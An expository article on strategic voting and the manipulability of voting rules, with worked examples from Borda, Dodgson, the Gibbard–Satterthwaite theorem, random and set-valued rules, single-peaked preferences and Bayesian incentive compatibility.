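# Manipulation of voting rules: what a strategic voter can gain, and what the voter must know

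## What manipulating a voting rule means

A voting rule turns the preferences that people report into one decision. Clubs, faculties and parliaments use such rules to fill posts and settle questions. The rule counts only what voters report, so a voter who expects a better result from a false report has a reason to make one. Social choice theorists, who use mathematics and economics to study collective decisions, call such misreporting manipulation, or strategic voting.

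Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a points system to the French Academy of Sciences in the 18th century. According to McLean (2019), in *Voting*, when the Academy used it to elect new members, voters ranked their favourite's most dangerous rival last. Borda complained, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that almost every rule for three or more alternatives gives some voter, in some situation, a reason to lie. Much of the research since then has been about how serious this problem is.

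### Rules and their properties

Suppose eleven electors must choose one of four candidates, a, b, c and d, and each elector ranks all four. The list of the eleven rankings is called a profile. A voting rule is a function that picks one winner for every possible profile. The profile below comes from a pamphlet that Charles Dodgson, an Oxford mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, wrote for his college in 1873.

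| Number of electors | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | a, c, d, b |
| 4 | b, a, c, d |
| 3 | c, a, d, b |
| 1 | d, a, c, b |

Plurality counts only first choices. In this example, b wins with four of the eleven first choices although the other seven electors rank b last, a result Dodgson considered outrageous.

Instant runoff eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers each of that candidate's ballots to the next remaining candidate listed on it, and repeats. Here, d goes out first and d's single ballot goes to a, which leaves a and b with four votes each and c with three. Then c goes out, c's three ballots go to a, and a beats b by 7 to 4.

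Under the Borda count with m alternatives, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last, and the alternative with the highest total wins. In this example, the totals are 25 for a, 20 for c, 12 for b and 9 for d.

Candidate a is also the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in a pairwise majority vote. It beats b by 7 to 4, c by 8 to 3 and d by 10 to 1. Some profiles have no Condorcet winner. If three voters have the rankings abc, bca and cab, then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two votes to one. Dodgson called such majorities cyclical.

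A rule is anonymous if its result does not depend on which voter cast which ballot. Plurality, instant runoff and the Borda count are anonymous, since we can find their winners from the table above without knowing who cast each ballot. A dictatorial rule, which always picks the favourite of one fixed voter, is not anonymous. If the dictator is one of the three voters who put a first, and she exchanges ballots with the voter who put d first, the winner changes from a to d.

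A rule is Pareto optimal if it never picks an alternative when everyone prefers some other one. In Dodgson's profile, ten of the eleven electors rank a above d. If the eleventh also ranked a above d, a Pareto optimal rule could not elect d.

Nurmi points out in *Reflections on the Significance of Misrepresenting Preferences* that very few voting rules in use always name a single winner without a way to settle ties. In the examples that follow, ties go to the alternative that comes first in the alphabet.

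### When a voter manipulates

The voter who ranks d, a, c, b cannot get d elected under plurality, and if she votes honestly, her last choice, b, wins. If she votes for a instead, a and b tie with four votes each, and her second choice, a, wins the tie-break.

In general, let $P_i$ be voter i's true ranking, $P_{-i}$ the rankings that everyone else reports, and $f$ the rule. Voter i manipulates $f$ if reporting some false ranking $P_i'$ leads to an outcome $f(P_i', P_{-i})$ that she prefers, by her true ranking, to the outcome $f(P_i, P_{-i})$ from reporting $P_i$. A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can do this in any profile. Majority voting between two alternatives is strategy-proof, because a vote for the alternative you like less can only help it. Dictatorship is also strategy-proof, because the dictator already gets her favourite and nobody else's ballot affects the outcome.

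Green-Armytage (2023), in *A Dodgson-Hare Synthesis*, distinguishes compromising from burying. Voters compromise when they raise a candidate to make that candidate win, as the elector above did with a. They bury when they lower one candidate to help another whom they prefer, as the members of the Academy did. Burying can be powerful under the Borda count. In one of Green-Armytage's examples, 60 voters rank b, a, c and 40 rank a, b, c, so b wins by 160 points to 140 if everyone votes honestly. If the 40 report a, c, b instead, b falls to 120 points and a wins with 140, even though 60 per cent of the voters rank b first. Plurality and instant runoff are never vulnerable to burying, but both are vulnerable to compromising.

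The definition holds the other ballots fixed, and Nurmi thinks readers often don't take that condition seriously enough. Even when a profitable lie exists, voters may not manage to tell it. Nurmi's example is a two-round runoff, which with three candidates works like instant runoff. Eight voters rank a, b, c, five rank c, a, b and four rank b, c, a. Honest voting eliminates b, and c then beats a by 9 to 8. If two of the eight report b, a, c, the first round eliminates c instead and a wins the runoff by 11 to 6. But one liar is too few, since b and c then tie for the remaining runoff spot, and with four liars b wins. The four supporters of b may also learn of the plan and vote for c, which gives c an outright majority and prevents a, their worst outcome, from winning.

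Dodgson (1876), in *A Method of Taking Votes on More than Two Issues*, considers a committee that votes on candidates two at a time. He complains that insincere votes make the election "more of a game of skill than a real test" of what the electors want. Since nobody could prevent such votes, he thought everyone should at least know how to win the game, so he printed the rule that a voter who wants neither of the two candidates in a division should vote against the more popular one. A candidate who would have beaten all the others under honest voting may then lose once, which creates a cycle and gives the voter's favourite another chance.

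### One lie in two elections

Voter 1's true ranking is a, b, c. She and four others vote under the Borda count, and she is considering reporting a, c, b, which buries b. The table shows what happens in two elections that differ only in the other four ballots.

| | Other four ballots | Voter 1 reports a, b, c | Voter 1 reports a, c, b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election 1 | a, b, c (twice); b, c, a (twice) | a 6, b 7, c 2: b wins | a 6, b 6, c 3: a wins the tie |
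| Election 2 | b, c, a; c, b, a; b, a, c; c, a, b | a 4, b 6, c 5: b wins | a 4, b 5, c 6: c wins |

In both elections, the lie moves one point from b to c. In Election 1, this brings b level with a, and c is still too far behind to win. In Election 2, c starts only one point behind b, so the lie elects c, the alternative that voter 1 likes least.

How often a false ranking helps a voter is a separate question from whether one ever does. Voter 1 has five false rankings to choose from. In Election 1, only a, c, b improves the result for her, and the other four leave b the winner. In Election 2, none of them helps. The other voters give a only two points and b and c five each, so a cannot win whatever she reports. Two of the false rankings leave b the winner and three elect c. Election 1 alone proves that the Borda count is not strategy-proof, because a rule fails that test whether a voter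 can gain by lying in one profile in a million or one in three.

A ranking shows that voter 1 prefers a to b but not by how much, so it doesn't determine the size of her gain from lying. If her utility is 1 for a, 0 for c and some value v in between for b, she gains 1−v by lying in Election 1 and loses v by lying in Election 2. If b is nearly as good as a, say v = 0.9, she gains 0.1 in the first case and loses 0.9 in the second.

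Manipulation also affects other voters. In Election 1, voter 1's lie changes the winner from b to a, which is the worst outcome for the two voters who rank b, c, a. But a is the Condorcet winner and the first choice of three of the five voters, and it lost the honest Borda count, so voter 1 has not clearly wronged them. In Election 2, the lie replaces the Condorcet winner, b, with c.

The theorems on manipulation assume that a voter reports whatever serves her own ranking best. They do not address whether she is right to do so, and so they do not settle such cases. Conitzer and Walsh note in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* that "manipulation" is a technical term for a strategically false report, and that one may well deny that such a report is manipulative in the ordinary sense. Even Dodgson, who disliked the results, was sure that colleagues who voted this way believed it honourable.

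Conitzer and Walsh give several reasons to worry about manipulation, though they mention Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees's view that democrats need not. An alternative that most people like may lose because everyone expects it to lose, and the count will never show how popular it was. Voters also spend effort working out how to vote, and all of them might be better off if nobody did. Well-informed voters also gain more from their votes than badly informed ones.

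### What the voter knows

Voter 1's true ranking, the honest winner and the lie are the same in both elections. Only the other four ballots differ, so whether she lies depends on what she knows about them. Researchers consider four levels of knowledge.

With full knowledge, the voter has seen every other ballot. She can compute the result of each ballot she might cast, so she lies in Election 1 and tells the truth in Election 2. The classical definition of manipulation implicitly assumes full knowledge. *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information* (Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori, 2025) calls this assumption unrealistic in many contexts, but adds that manipulation becomes a much more significant problem if a voter can do it with a little information that is easy to get.

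A poll provides information of this kind, and its usefulness to a voter depends on what the pollster publishes. Suppose all five voters answer truthfully. If the pollster publishes the Borda scores, voter 1 can subtract her own points and find that the others give a, b and c 4, 6 and 2 points in Election 1, or 2, 5 and 5 in Election 2. Under the Borda count, these totals are as useful to her as the ballots themselves. If the pollster publishes only the winner, she learns only that b is ahead, which is true in both elections.

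Berzi and colleagues use a cautious test for such a voter. A lie counts as manipulation only if it leaves her no worse off in every profile that fits her information and better off in at least one. Reporting a, c, b fails that test here because Election 2 fits her information. Real polls are even less precise because they reach only some voters. *An Enriched Model of Strategic Voting under Uncertainty* (Surugue and Destercke, 2026) describes two common ways to model this uncertainty, either as a set of scores the voter considers possible or as a probability for each possible score.

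The third level is a prior, a voter's probability distribution over the rankings of the others. Suppose voter 1 believes she is in Election 1 with probability p and in Election 2 otherwise. The honest report gives her b, with utility v, in either election. The lie gives her a with probability p and c with probability 1−p, for an expected utility of p, so she should lie exactly when p is greater than v. At even odds, a voter with v = 0.2 should lie, while a voter with the same ranking and v = 0.9 should not. Conitzer and Walsh note that a voter may maximise her expected utility by telling the truth and still find, once she sees the ballots, that a lie would have served her better.

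At the fourth level, the voter knows nothing about the other ballots. Dodgson recommended a preliminary vote on paper because he thought electors who cannot see one another's votes have less reason to misreport their own opinions. Surugue and Destercke, who study plurality, go further and write that a voter can strategise only if she has some information about the election.

That is too strong in general, at least if she knows the rule and the number of voters. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (Arribillaga, Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2026) considers voters who know only which outcomes each of their reports leaves possible. For a single such voter, a lie is an obvious manipulation if its worst possible outcome is better for her than the worst possible outcome of reporting honestly, or if its best possible outcome is better than the best possible outcome of reporting honestly. Voter 1's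 lie is not an obvious manipulation, because a, b and c are all possible whether she lies or not. If the other four voters all rank the same alternative first, it gets at least eight points and no rival gets more than six, so it wins whatever she reports.

With two voters and plurality, however, such a lie exists. Suppose a voter ranks c, a, b. If she votes for c and the other person votes for b, the alphabetical tie-break elects b, her worst outcome. If she votes for a, then a wins whatever the other person does. She can therefore rule out b without knowing anything about the other ballot, but she gives up the chance of c. A cautious voter might still vote for a, although this lie fails the test of Berzi and colleagues, because the other person may have voted for c. In larger electorates one voter cannot force an outcome in this way. Arribillaga and colleagues prove that, under plurality,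 the smallest group with an obvious manipulation contains half of the voters, rounded up.

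## 1973–1980: the proof that almost every rule can be manipulated

In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that every reasonable voting rule for three or more alternatives sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. Gibbard, also a philosopher, published a proof in 1973. The economist Mark Satterthwaite found one independently and circulated it in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions* (Satterthwaite, 1974), a year before it appeared in a journal. According to *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018), Gibbard worked from an earlier impossibility theorem and Satterthwaite argued by induction.

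### What the theorem covers

Gibbard (1977) states the theorem precisely in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*. If a rule picks a single alternative from the voters' rankings without using chance, voters may report any ranking, and at least three alternatives can win, then the rule is either manipulable or dictatorial. An alternative "can win" if it wins in at least one profile. The dictator is a voter who always gets her favourite among the alternatives that can win. The theorem holds whether or not ballots allow ties.

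Conitzer and Walsh give a slightly weaker version of the theorem, which also exempts rules under which one alternative never wins. Gibbard's version covers those rules too, as long as at least three alternatives can win. If a club bars one of its five candidates from winning, four can still win, so its rule is still manipulable or dictatorial. Other rules can be strategy-proof only if the club reduces the possible winners to two. Simple majority is then strategy-proof, and so is a rule that elects a if two thirds of the voters prefer it and b otherwise.

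### A proof for two voters and three alternatives

With two voters and the alternatives a, b and c, each voter has six possible rankings, which makes 36 profiles. Nurmi describes a proof that first shows the rule must be Pareto optimal and then goes through all 36. A few profiles are enough if we use Ninjbat's idea of looking for voters who get an alternative elected when everyone else ranks it last.

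Assume that the rule is strategy-proof and that a, b and c can all win. We write abc for the ranking a, b, c.

If both voters rank an alternative x first, x must win. We can start from some profile in which x wins and replace voter 1's ranking with any ranking that has x on top. The winner is still x, because otherwise a voter who truly held the new ranking could report the old one and get her favourite, which strategy-proofness forbids. By the same argument, x still wins when we then replace voter 2's ranking with any ranking that has x on top, and these two replacements can produce every profile in which both voters rank x first.

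The rule must also be Pareto optimal. Suppose y wins although both voters prefer x to y, and voter 1 switches to reporting xyz. If z then won, a voter who truly holds xyz would gain by reporting the old ranking, which elects y. If x won, a voter who truly holds the old ranking would gain by reporting xyz. So y still wins. By the same argument, y still wins when voter 2 also switches to xyz. This is impossible because both voters now rank x first.

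Let voter 1 report abc and voter 2 report bac. Both prefer a to c, so the winner is a or b. Suppose a wins. The table shows what follows.

| Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Winner | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | bac | a | Our assumption |
| abc | bca | a | Both prefer b to c, so c cannot win. If b won, a voter 2 with the true ranking bac would report bca. |
| abc | anything | a | A voter 2 with the true ranking bca likes a least, so she would use any report that changed the winner. |
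| acb | anything | a | Otherwise voter 1 would report abc and get her favourite. |
| cab | bca | c | Voter 1 can get a by reporting abc, so her last choice, b, cannot win. Both prefer c to a, so a cannot win. |
| cba | bca | c | Otherwise voter 1 would report cab and get her favourite. |

The first four rows show that a wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. The last row is the first row with a and c exchanged, so the same steps show that c wins whenever voter 1 ranks it first. If we exchange b and c in the last two rows and repeat the steps, we get the same result for b. Voter 1 is therefore a dictator. If b had won in the first row, the same argument with the two voters exchanged would show that voter 2 is a dictator.

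Every row after the first uses strategy-proofness. If a rule has three possible winners and no dictator, at least one of these steps must fail, and the failure gives a profile in which some voter gains by lying.

For larger electorates, Ninjbat calls a group decisive if an alternative wins whenever all the group's members rank it first. The whole electorate is decisive, and Ninjbat proves that every decisive group of two or more voters contains a smaller decisive group, so repeatedly shrinking the group leaves a single decisive voter. In the proof, one member of the group ranks a first and b last, the other members rank b first and a last, and everyone outside the group ranks a first and b last. If b wins, the other members are decisive because they have elected an alternative that everyone else ranks last. If a wins, a series of replacements like those in the table shows that the one member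 is decisive alone.

### Changing the ballot does not help

Gibbard's 1973 article covers voting rules that ask for grades, points or a list of acceptable candidates, as well as those that ask for rankings. It introduced the game form, which Miller (2007), in *Power in Game Forms*, describes as a game without any information about the players' preferences. Each player chooses an action, and the actions together determine an outcome. A game form is straightforward if every player, whatever her preferences, has a dominant strategy, which is an action that serves her at least as well as any other no matter what the other players do. Gibbard proved that every straightforward game form with three or more outcomes is dictatorial, meaning that one player can force any outcome she likes.

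Under approval voting, a voter's best ballot can depend on how the others vote. Each voter approves as many candidates as she likes, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. Suppose there are three voters, ties go to the alphabetically first candidate, and voter 1 ranks a, b, c. If one of the others approves only b and the other only c, voter 1 should approve only a. This creates a three-way tie, which a wins, while any other ballot elects b or c. But if one of the others approves b and c and the other only c, approving only a elects c, her worst outcome. Approving both a and b instead ties b with c and elects b.

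Both ballots are honest, since a voter who ranks a, b, c can sincerely approve a alone or both a and b. But she cannot choose the better ballot without knowing how the others will vote, and a voter who fills in a ranking has the same problem.

The result for game forms follows from the one for rankings. If a game form were straightforward, an agent could ask each player for her ranking and play her dominant strategy for her. No player could gain by reporting a false ranking, because it could only make the agent play a different action, and no action serves her better than the dominant one. The agent and the game form together would therefore be a strategy-proof voting rule. Every outcome x of the game form could still occur. If we start from actions that lead to x and replace them, one player at a time, with the dominant strategy of someone who likes x best, x remains the outcome, because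 each replacement must do at least as well for that player as the action it replaces. With three or more outcomes, the voting rule must then have a dictator, and so must the game form. Conitzer and Walsh mention this kind of argument as a version of the revelation principle, a standard tool in the design of auctions and other mechanisms.

However, a dictatorial game form need not be straightforward. Suppose voter 1 may either name the winner or abstain, in which case the others use the Borda count. She can force any outcome, but the others still have to vote strategically whenever she abstains.

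The theorem assumes that voters may have any preferences over the outcomes. Rules that charge voters money can avoid it, since everyone can be expected to prefer paying less. The other ways to avoid it are to change what the rule produces or to restrict which preferences voters may have.

### Letting chance decide

A rule can give each alternative a probability of winning and then draw the winner by lot. A voter's ranking alone does not determine which lottery she prefers, so her utilities matter. Gibbard called such a rule manipulable if a voter can raise her expected utility by reporting a false ranking, for some profile and some utilities that fit her true ranking.

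He proved that every strategy-proof rule of this kind is a mixture

$$d = \alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2 + \dots + \alpha_m d_m,$$

where the weights α are positive and add up to 1. In effect, the rule draws one of the component rules by lot and applies it. Each component is either unilateral, so that only one voter's ballot affects the result, or duple, so that only two alternatives can ever win.

Random dictatorship mixes unilateral rules. It draws one ballot from a hat and elects that voter's first choice. With n voters, a voter's expected utility is

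$$\frac{1}{n}\,u(\text{the alternative she puts first}) + (\text{a part that does not depend on her ballot}).$$

She maximises this by putting her true favourite first, whatever the others do. The rest of her ranking has no effect, so she has no reason to falsify it.

Gibbard also describes a rule that draws two alternatives from the hat and lets the majority choose between them on the ballots already cast. If a voter misreports her preference on the chosen pair, she can only help the alternative she likes less. Applied to the eleven electors in Dodgson's profile, the two rules give these probabilities:

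| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 3/11 | 4/11 | 3/11 | 1/11 |
| Majority vote on a random pair | 1/2 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Candidate a beats every other candidate by a majority, but random dictatorship gives a smaller chance to a than to b, whom seven of the eleven electors rank last. Candidate a has a better chance under the random pair, but that rule also elects d one time in six, because d beats b. It would still do so if the only elector who prefers d to a switched, so that everyone preferred a to d. The random pair is therefore not Pareto optimal.

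Gibbard credits the economist Hugo Sonnenschein with the corollary that when there are three or more alternatives, a rule that is both strategy-proof and Pareto optimal must be a mixture of dictatorships. The mixture cannot include a duple rule, because that rule would sometimes elect one of its two alternatives even when everyone preferred a third. If the rule must also be anonymous, it must be random dictatorship, in which every voter has the same chance of being the dictator.

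Random dictatorship is also bad at selecting compromises. Suppose one voter's utilities for a, b and c are 1, 0.9 and 0, and another's are 0, 0.9 and 1. Drawing one of their ballots at random gives each an expected utility of 0.5, although b would give each 0.9 for certain. Gibbard proved that a strategy-proof rule for three or more alternatives can avoid all such losses only if it is an outright dictatorship. He called mixtures of unilateral and duple rules "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extended the analysis from ballots to game forms.

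These results depend on a strict test, which a rule fails if a lie benefits the voter under even one set of utilities. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (Brandt and Lederer, 2024) examines a weaker test, which a rule fails only if some lie benefits the voter under every set of utilities that fits the voter's ranking. Many more rules pass this test when ballots have no ties. One is the Condorcet rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every alternative the same chance. Another is a family of rules that elect each alternative with probability proportional to its number of first choices raised to some power k. With k = 1 this is random dictatorship, and as k grows it gets arbitrarily close to plurality.

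A rule can pass the weaker test even if some voters can gain by lying. Suppose voter 1 ranks a, b, c, voter 2 ranks b, a, c and voter 3 ranks c, b, a. Under the Condorcet rule, b wins, because it beats both a and c by two votes to one. If voter 1 reports a, c, b, then c beats b, b beats a and a beats c, so each alternative wins with probability one third. Let her utilities be 1 for a, v for b and 0 for c. The lie changes her expected utility from v to (1+v)/3, which is a gain if v is below one half. Brandt and Lederer's test doesn't count this lie as a manipulation, because voters with the same ranking but v above one half would lose by it. But voter 1 knows her own utilities, and if v = 0.2, the lie doubles her expected utility from 0.2 to 0.4.

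### Letting several alternatives win

Many theorists object to the theorem's requirement of a single winner. Brandt, Bullinger and Lederer (2021) explain why in *On the Indecisiveness of Kelly-Strategyproof Social Choice Functions*, using an example with two voters, one who prefers a and one who prefers b. A rule that treats both voters alike and both alternatives alike has no basis for choosing between a and b. A rule that may return a set of winners can declare a tie, but we then have to define when a voter prefers one set to another before we can say whether she gains from a lie.

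In 1977, Jerry Kelly proposed a cautious way to compare sets of possible winners. A voter prefers set X to set Y if every member of X is at least as good for her as every member of Y, and at least one member of X is strictly better than some member of Y. Someone who ranks a, b, c prefers {a} to {a, b} and {a, b} to {b, c}. She cannot compare {b} with {a, b, c}, because a is better than b and c is worse. Brandt and colleagues point out that this suits a voter who has no idea how somebody will later choose from the set. She prefers X to Y only if every lottery that gives all members of X, and nobody else, a chance of winning has a higher expected utility than every such lottery over Y, for any utilities that fit her ranking.

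A version of the Condorcet rule returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and all the alternatives if there is none. In the example with three voters, voter 1's lie changes the result from {b} to {a, b, c}, which is not a gain under Kelly's comparison. Gärdenfors (1976), in *Manipulation of social choice functions*, observed that nobody can manipulate this rule when rankings have no ties. His main theorem, as Nurmi reports it, is that if rankings may contain ties, a voter can manipulate every anonymous rule that treats alternatives alike and elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Nurmi considers this result more useful in practice than the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because it covers rules that can end in a tie.

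Whether voters can manipulate the Pareto rule depends on how they compare sets of alternatives. The rule returns every Pareto optimal alternative. An alternative is Pareto optimal if no other is at least as good for everyone and better for someone. In *Manipulation and the Pareto Rule*, Feldman (1979) tried seven ways of comparing sets and found that voters can manipulate the rule under three of them but not under the other four.

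In one of his examples, voter 1 ranks a, b, c, d and voter 2 ranks d, c, a, b. The Pareto rule returns {a, c, d}, since both voters prefer a to b. If voter 1 reports b, a, d, c, it returns {a, b, d}. Her lie replaces c with b, which she prefers. If she expects a fair draw among the winners, she gains regardless of her exact utilities. If she looks only at the best member of each set, or only at the worst, she gains nothing, because a and d are in both sets. The lie is not a gain under Kelly's comparison either, because the new set contains d, the old one contained a, and she prefers a to d.

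John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a more general negative result in 2000. They considered optimists, who judge a set by its best member, and pessimists, who judge it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three alternatives, the rule is anonymous, and each alternative is the only winner in some profile. Then an optimist or a pessimist can manipulate the rule unless the set of winners always includes every voter's favourite. The Pareto rule always includes everyone's favourite when rankings have no ties, so an optimist cannot gain by lying. Feldman proves separately that a pessimist cannot either. A lie helps her only if it removes y, the worst member of the set chosen when she votes honestly. But then the new set contains some x that all the other voters prefer to y. Since y was Pareto optimal, she must prefer y to x, so the new set is worse for her. Including every favourite can leave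 the choice undecided. In Dodgson's profile each of the four candidates is somebody's first choice, so all four win.

Kelly's more cautious comparison allows better strategy-proof rules, at least when rankings have no ties. One is the top cycle, the smallest set of alternatives whose members all beat every alternative outside it by a majority. Brandt and colleagues show that this advantage largely disappears when voters may rank alternatives as equal. A Pareto optimal rule that uses only the number of voters who prefer each alternative to each other one can then be strategy-proof only if the winners always include at least one of each voter's favourites. Every strategy-proof rule under which each alternative can be the sole winner must, in some profile, include among the winners an alternative that loses to all the others by a majority.

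A committee filling one post must eventually choose one candidate from the set, and Conitzer and Walsh note that the original theorems then apply again. In the example with three voters, suppose the committee breaks ties alphabetically. Voter 1's lie changes the result from {b} to {a, b, c}, and the tie-break elects a, her favourite. If the committee draws lots instead, it is using the lottery version of the Condorcet rule, and she gains if v is below one half. Set-valued rules prevent manipulation only if voters do not know how the final choice will be made and are cautious enough about that uncertainty.

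### Restricting the preferences

The proof for two voters used rankings of every kind, but on some questions many rankings are implausible. If a council is choosing a tax rate, someone who wants 10 per cent will probably prefer 20 per cent to 45. Preferences are single-peaked if the alternatives can be arranged in a line so that each voter has a favourite, her peak, and likes alternatives less the further they lie from it on either side. With five alternatives, only 16 of the 120 possible rankings fit a given line.

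For an odd number of voters, the median rule puts the peaks in order and picks the middle one. Suppose five voters want tax rates of 10, 15, 20, 30 and 45 per cent. The median is 20. The voter who wants 30 would like a higher rate, but reporting 45 or even 100 changes nothing, because two peaks still lie below 20 and two above it. She can move the median only by reporting a rate below 20. If she reports 12, the peaks become 10, 12, 15, 20 and 45, and the median falls to 15, which she likes less. The voters who want 10 and 15 can only raise the median, which they don't want, and the voter who wants 20 already has her preferred rate. Nobody can gain by lying, and the argument works for any odd number of voters.

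A voter can manipulate the average, however. The five rates average 24 per cent, but if the voter who wants 30 reports 60, the average rises to 30.

The median is also the Condorcet winner, because the voters who want 10, 15 and 20 prefer 20 per cent to any higher rate, and those who want 20, 30 and 45 prefer it to any lower one. In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin described a wider family of strategy-proof rules for single-peaked preferences, which add fixed peaks to the voters' own before taking the median. With suitable fixed peaks, the council could always pick the second-lowest of the voters' preferred rates, here 15 per cent.

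All this fails if even one voter's preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the voter who wants 45 per cent thinks public services are worth having only if well funded, so if she cannot have 45, she wants the tax as low as possible. If she reports 10, the reported peaks become 10, 10, 15, 20 and 30, and the median falls from 20 to 15, which she prefers. The council could reject ballots that are not single-peaked, but Conitzer and Walsh observe that this would just force such voters to misreport.

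Nurmi discusses a broader restriction from Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly, who showed that electing the Condorcet winner is strategy-proof if we consider only profiles that have one. Their theorem excludes lies that turn such a profile into one without a Condorcet winner, as voter 1's did in the example with three voters. Nurmi objects that these lies are the most obvious way to manipulate rules of this type.

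### What the theorem leaves open

Plurality with two voters, three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking is not dictatorial and can elect any of the three alternatives, so by the theorem some voter can manipulate it. Checking all 36 profiles shows that a voter can gain by lying in only four. In all four, as in the case described earlier, one voter ranks the alternatives c, a, b and the other ranks b first. The one who prefers c gets a instead of b by voting for a.

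If all profiles are equally likely, the chance that some voter can gain by lying is one in nine. The theorem gives no such figure, but *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) proves that, with three alternatives, a random lie by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Even when a profitable lie exists, finding it may take too much computation.

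The theorem also doesn't measure the gain. If the voter's utilities are 1 for c, v for a and 0 for b, the lie in these four profiles is worth v to her, which could be almost nothing or nearly as much as electing her favourite.

The theorem also does not require that she could know the lie would help her. If the other voter ranks a first, a wins however she votes. If the other voter ranks c first, her lie replaces c with a and she loses 1−v. Suppose she thinks the other voter is equally likely to favour a, b or c. She has one chance in three of gaining v and one in three of losing 1−v, so she should lie only if v is greater than one half.

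## 1979–2023: voters who hold probabilities about one another

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns whether a voter could ever gain by lying. A voter who fills in her ballot without seeing the others must judge whether lying would help her on average, given what she believes about them. A rule might let a voter gain by lying in a few unlikely profiles and still give every voter good reason to be honest. Economists have looked for such rules since the late 1970s. They found good ones for groups whose members can pay one another, but whether a voting rule qualifies depends heavily on what the voters believe.

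### When a lie pays on average

In the two Borda elections, burying b elects a with probability p, the probability of Election 1, and c otherwise. For any utilities that fit her ranking, voter 1's expected gain exceeds her expected loss when

$$p\,(u(a)-u(b)) > (1-p)\,(u(b)-u(c)),$$

which is the same as

$$p > \frac{u(b)-u(c)}{u(a)-u(c)}.$$

With utilities of 1, v and 0, the threshold is again v.

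Profiles in which the lie doesn't change the winner don't affect this comparison. Suppose she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the lie won't change the winner, a 6 per cent chance of Election 1 and a 4 per cent chance of Election 2. Election 1 is then one and a half times as likely as Election 2, so with u(b) = 0.5 she should lie. But her expected gain is only 0.06 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.01. Whether she should lie depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, but how much she can expect to gain also depends on their size.

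### Honesty as an equilibrium

A strategic voter needs probabilities for the ballots the others will cast, and those ballots depend on whether the others lie too. John Harsanyi's 1967–68 theory of games with incomplete information deals with this problem. Each player has a type, known only to her, that includes her preferences, and she has beliefs about everyone else's type. A strategy specifies what she reports for each type she might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player's strategy maximises her expected utility given her beliefs and the others' strategies. A voting rule is Bayesian incentive compatible if honest reporting by everyone is a Bayesian equilibrium. Such a rule gives a voter a reason to be honest only if she expects the others to be honest.

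Theorists concentrate on honest equilibria because of the revelation principle. Like the earlier argument about game forms, it replaces a procedure with an agent who asks the members for their true types, then plays their parts in an equilibrium of the original procedure. A member who lies makes the agent play as another type would, and the member could not have gained by playing that way in the original procedure. Honesty towards the agent is therefore an equilibrium, and it leads to the same decisions. So if no procedure with an honest equilibrium can achieve some result, no procedure can achieve it in equilibrium.

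Unlike the agent in the earlier argument, this one has to know the equilibrium, which depends on the players' beliefs, and may need to ask for utilities as well as rankings. In *Ordinal Bayesian Incentive Compatible Representations of Committees*, d'Aspremont and Peleg (1988) object that real voting procedures don't ask for utilities, so they study rules that use only rankings.

### What payments can do

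In 1979 Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet described a mechanism that uses payments to make honesty optimal on average. It chooses the option with the highest total value to the group and pays each person the expected value of that choice to everyone else, given her report.

Suppose two neighbours are deciding whether to build a shared shed. After paying for half of it, each of them would value it at −60, 30 or 90 dollars, and each thinks that the other's three possible values are equally likely. They build if the reported values add up to more than zero. Without further payments, a neighbour who values the shed at 30 should claim 90, because she then gets it even if the other reports −60. The mechanism adds these payments:

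| Her report | They build if the other reports | Payment to her |
|---|---|---|
| −60 | 90 | 90/3 = 30 |
| 30 | 30 or 90 | (30 + 90)/3 = 40 |
| 90 | anything | (−60 + 30 + 90)/3 = 20 |

If she claims 90, she gets the shed in one more case out of three, which is worth 10 dollars to her on average, but the payment she receives falls by 20 dollars. In general, the payment makes her expected reward equal to the expected total value for both neighbours. An honest report maximises that total, because the mechanism chooses whatever is best for both according to their reports. Each neighbour funds the other's payment, so no money leaves the group. Neither can influence the amount she pays, so funding the payments this way doesn't change anyone's incentives.

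The payments in the table depend on the probabilities. If she believes that the other neighbour values the shed at −60 with probability q, claiming 90 gains her 30q on average and costs her 20, so she should lie if q is above two thirds. The payments can therefore deter this lie even if the designer is somewhat wrong about her beliefs, but not if the error is too large.

A voting rule without payments cannot reproduce this mechanism. Payments can penalize exaggeration without changing the decision, and money provides a common unit for everyone's gains and losses. Without payments, a rule can reward or punish a voter only by changing each alternative's chance of winning, which affects the other voters too. Rankings also omit how much the others would gain or lose.

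### A test for rules that use rankings

Let $\mu_i(P_{-i}\mid P_i)$ be the probability that voter i gives to the others having the rankings $P_{-i}$ when her own is $P_i$. A rule f satisfies ordinal Bayesian incentive compatibility if, for every voter i, every true ranking $P_i$, every false ranking $P_i'$ and every utility function u that fits $P_i$,

$$\sum_{P_{-i}} u\big(f(P_i,P_{-i})\big)\,\mu_i(P_{-i}\mid P_i)\;\ge\;\sum_{P_{-i}} u\big(f(P_i',P_{-i})\big)\,\mu_i(P_{-i}\mid P_i).$$

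d'Aspremont and Peleg introduced this condition and showed that it has an equivalent form without utilities. For every number k, an honest report must give the voter at least as high a probability of getting one of her k best alternatives as any lie does. If some lie raised that probability, a voter with utilities close to 1 for those k alternatives and close to 0 for the rest would tell it.

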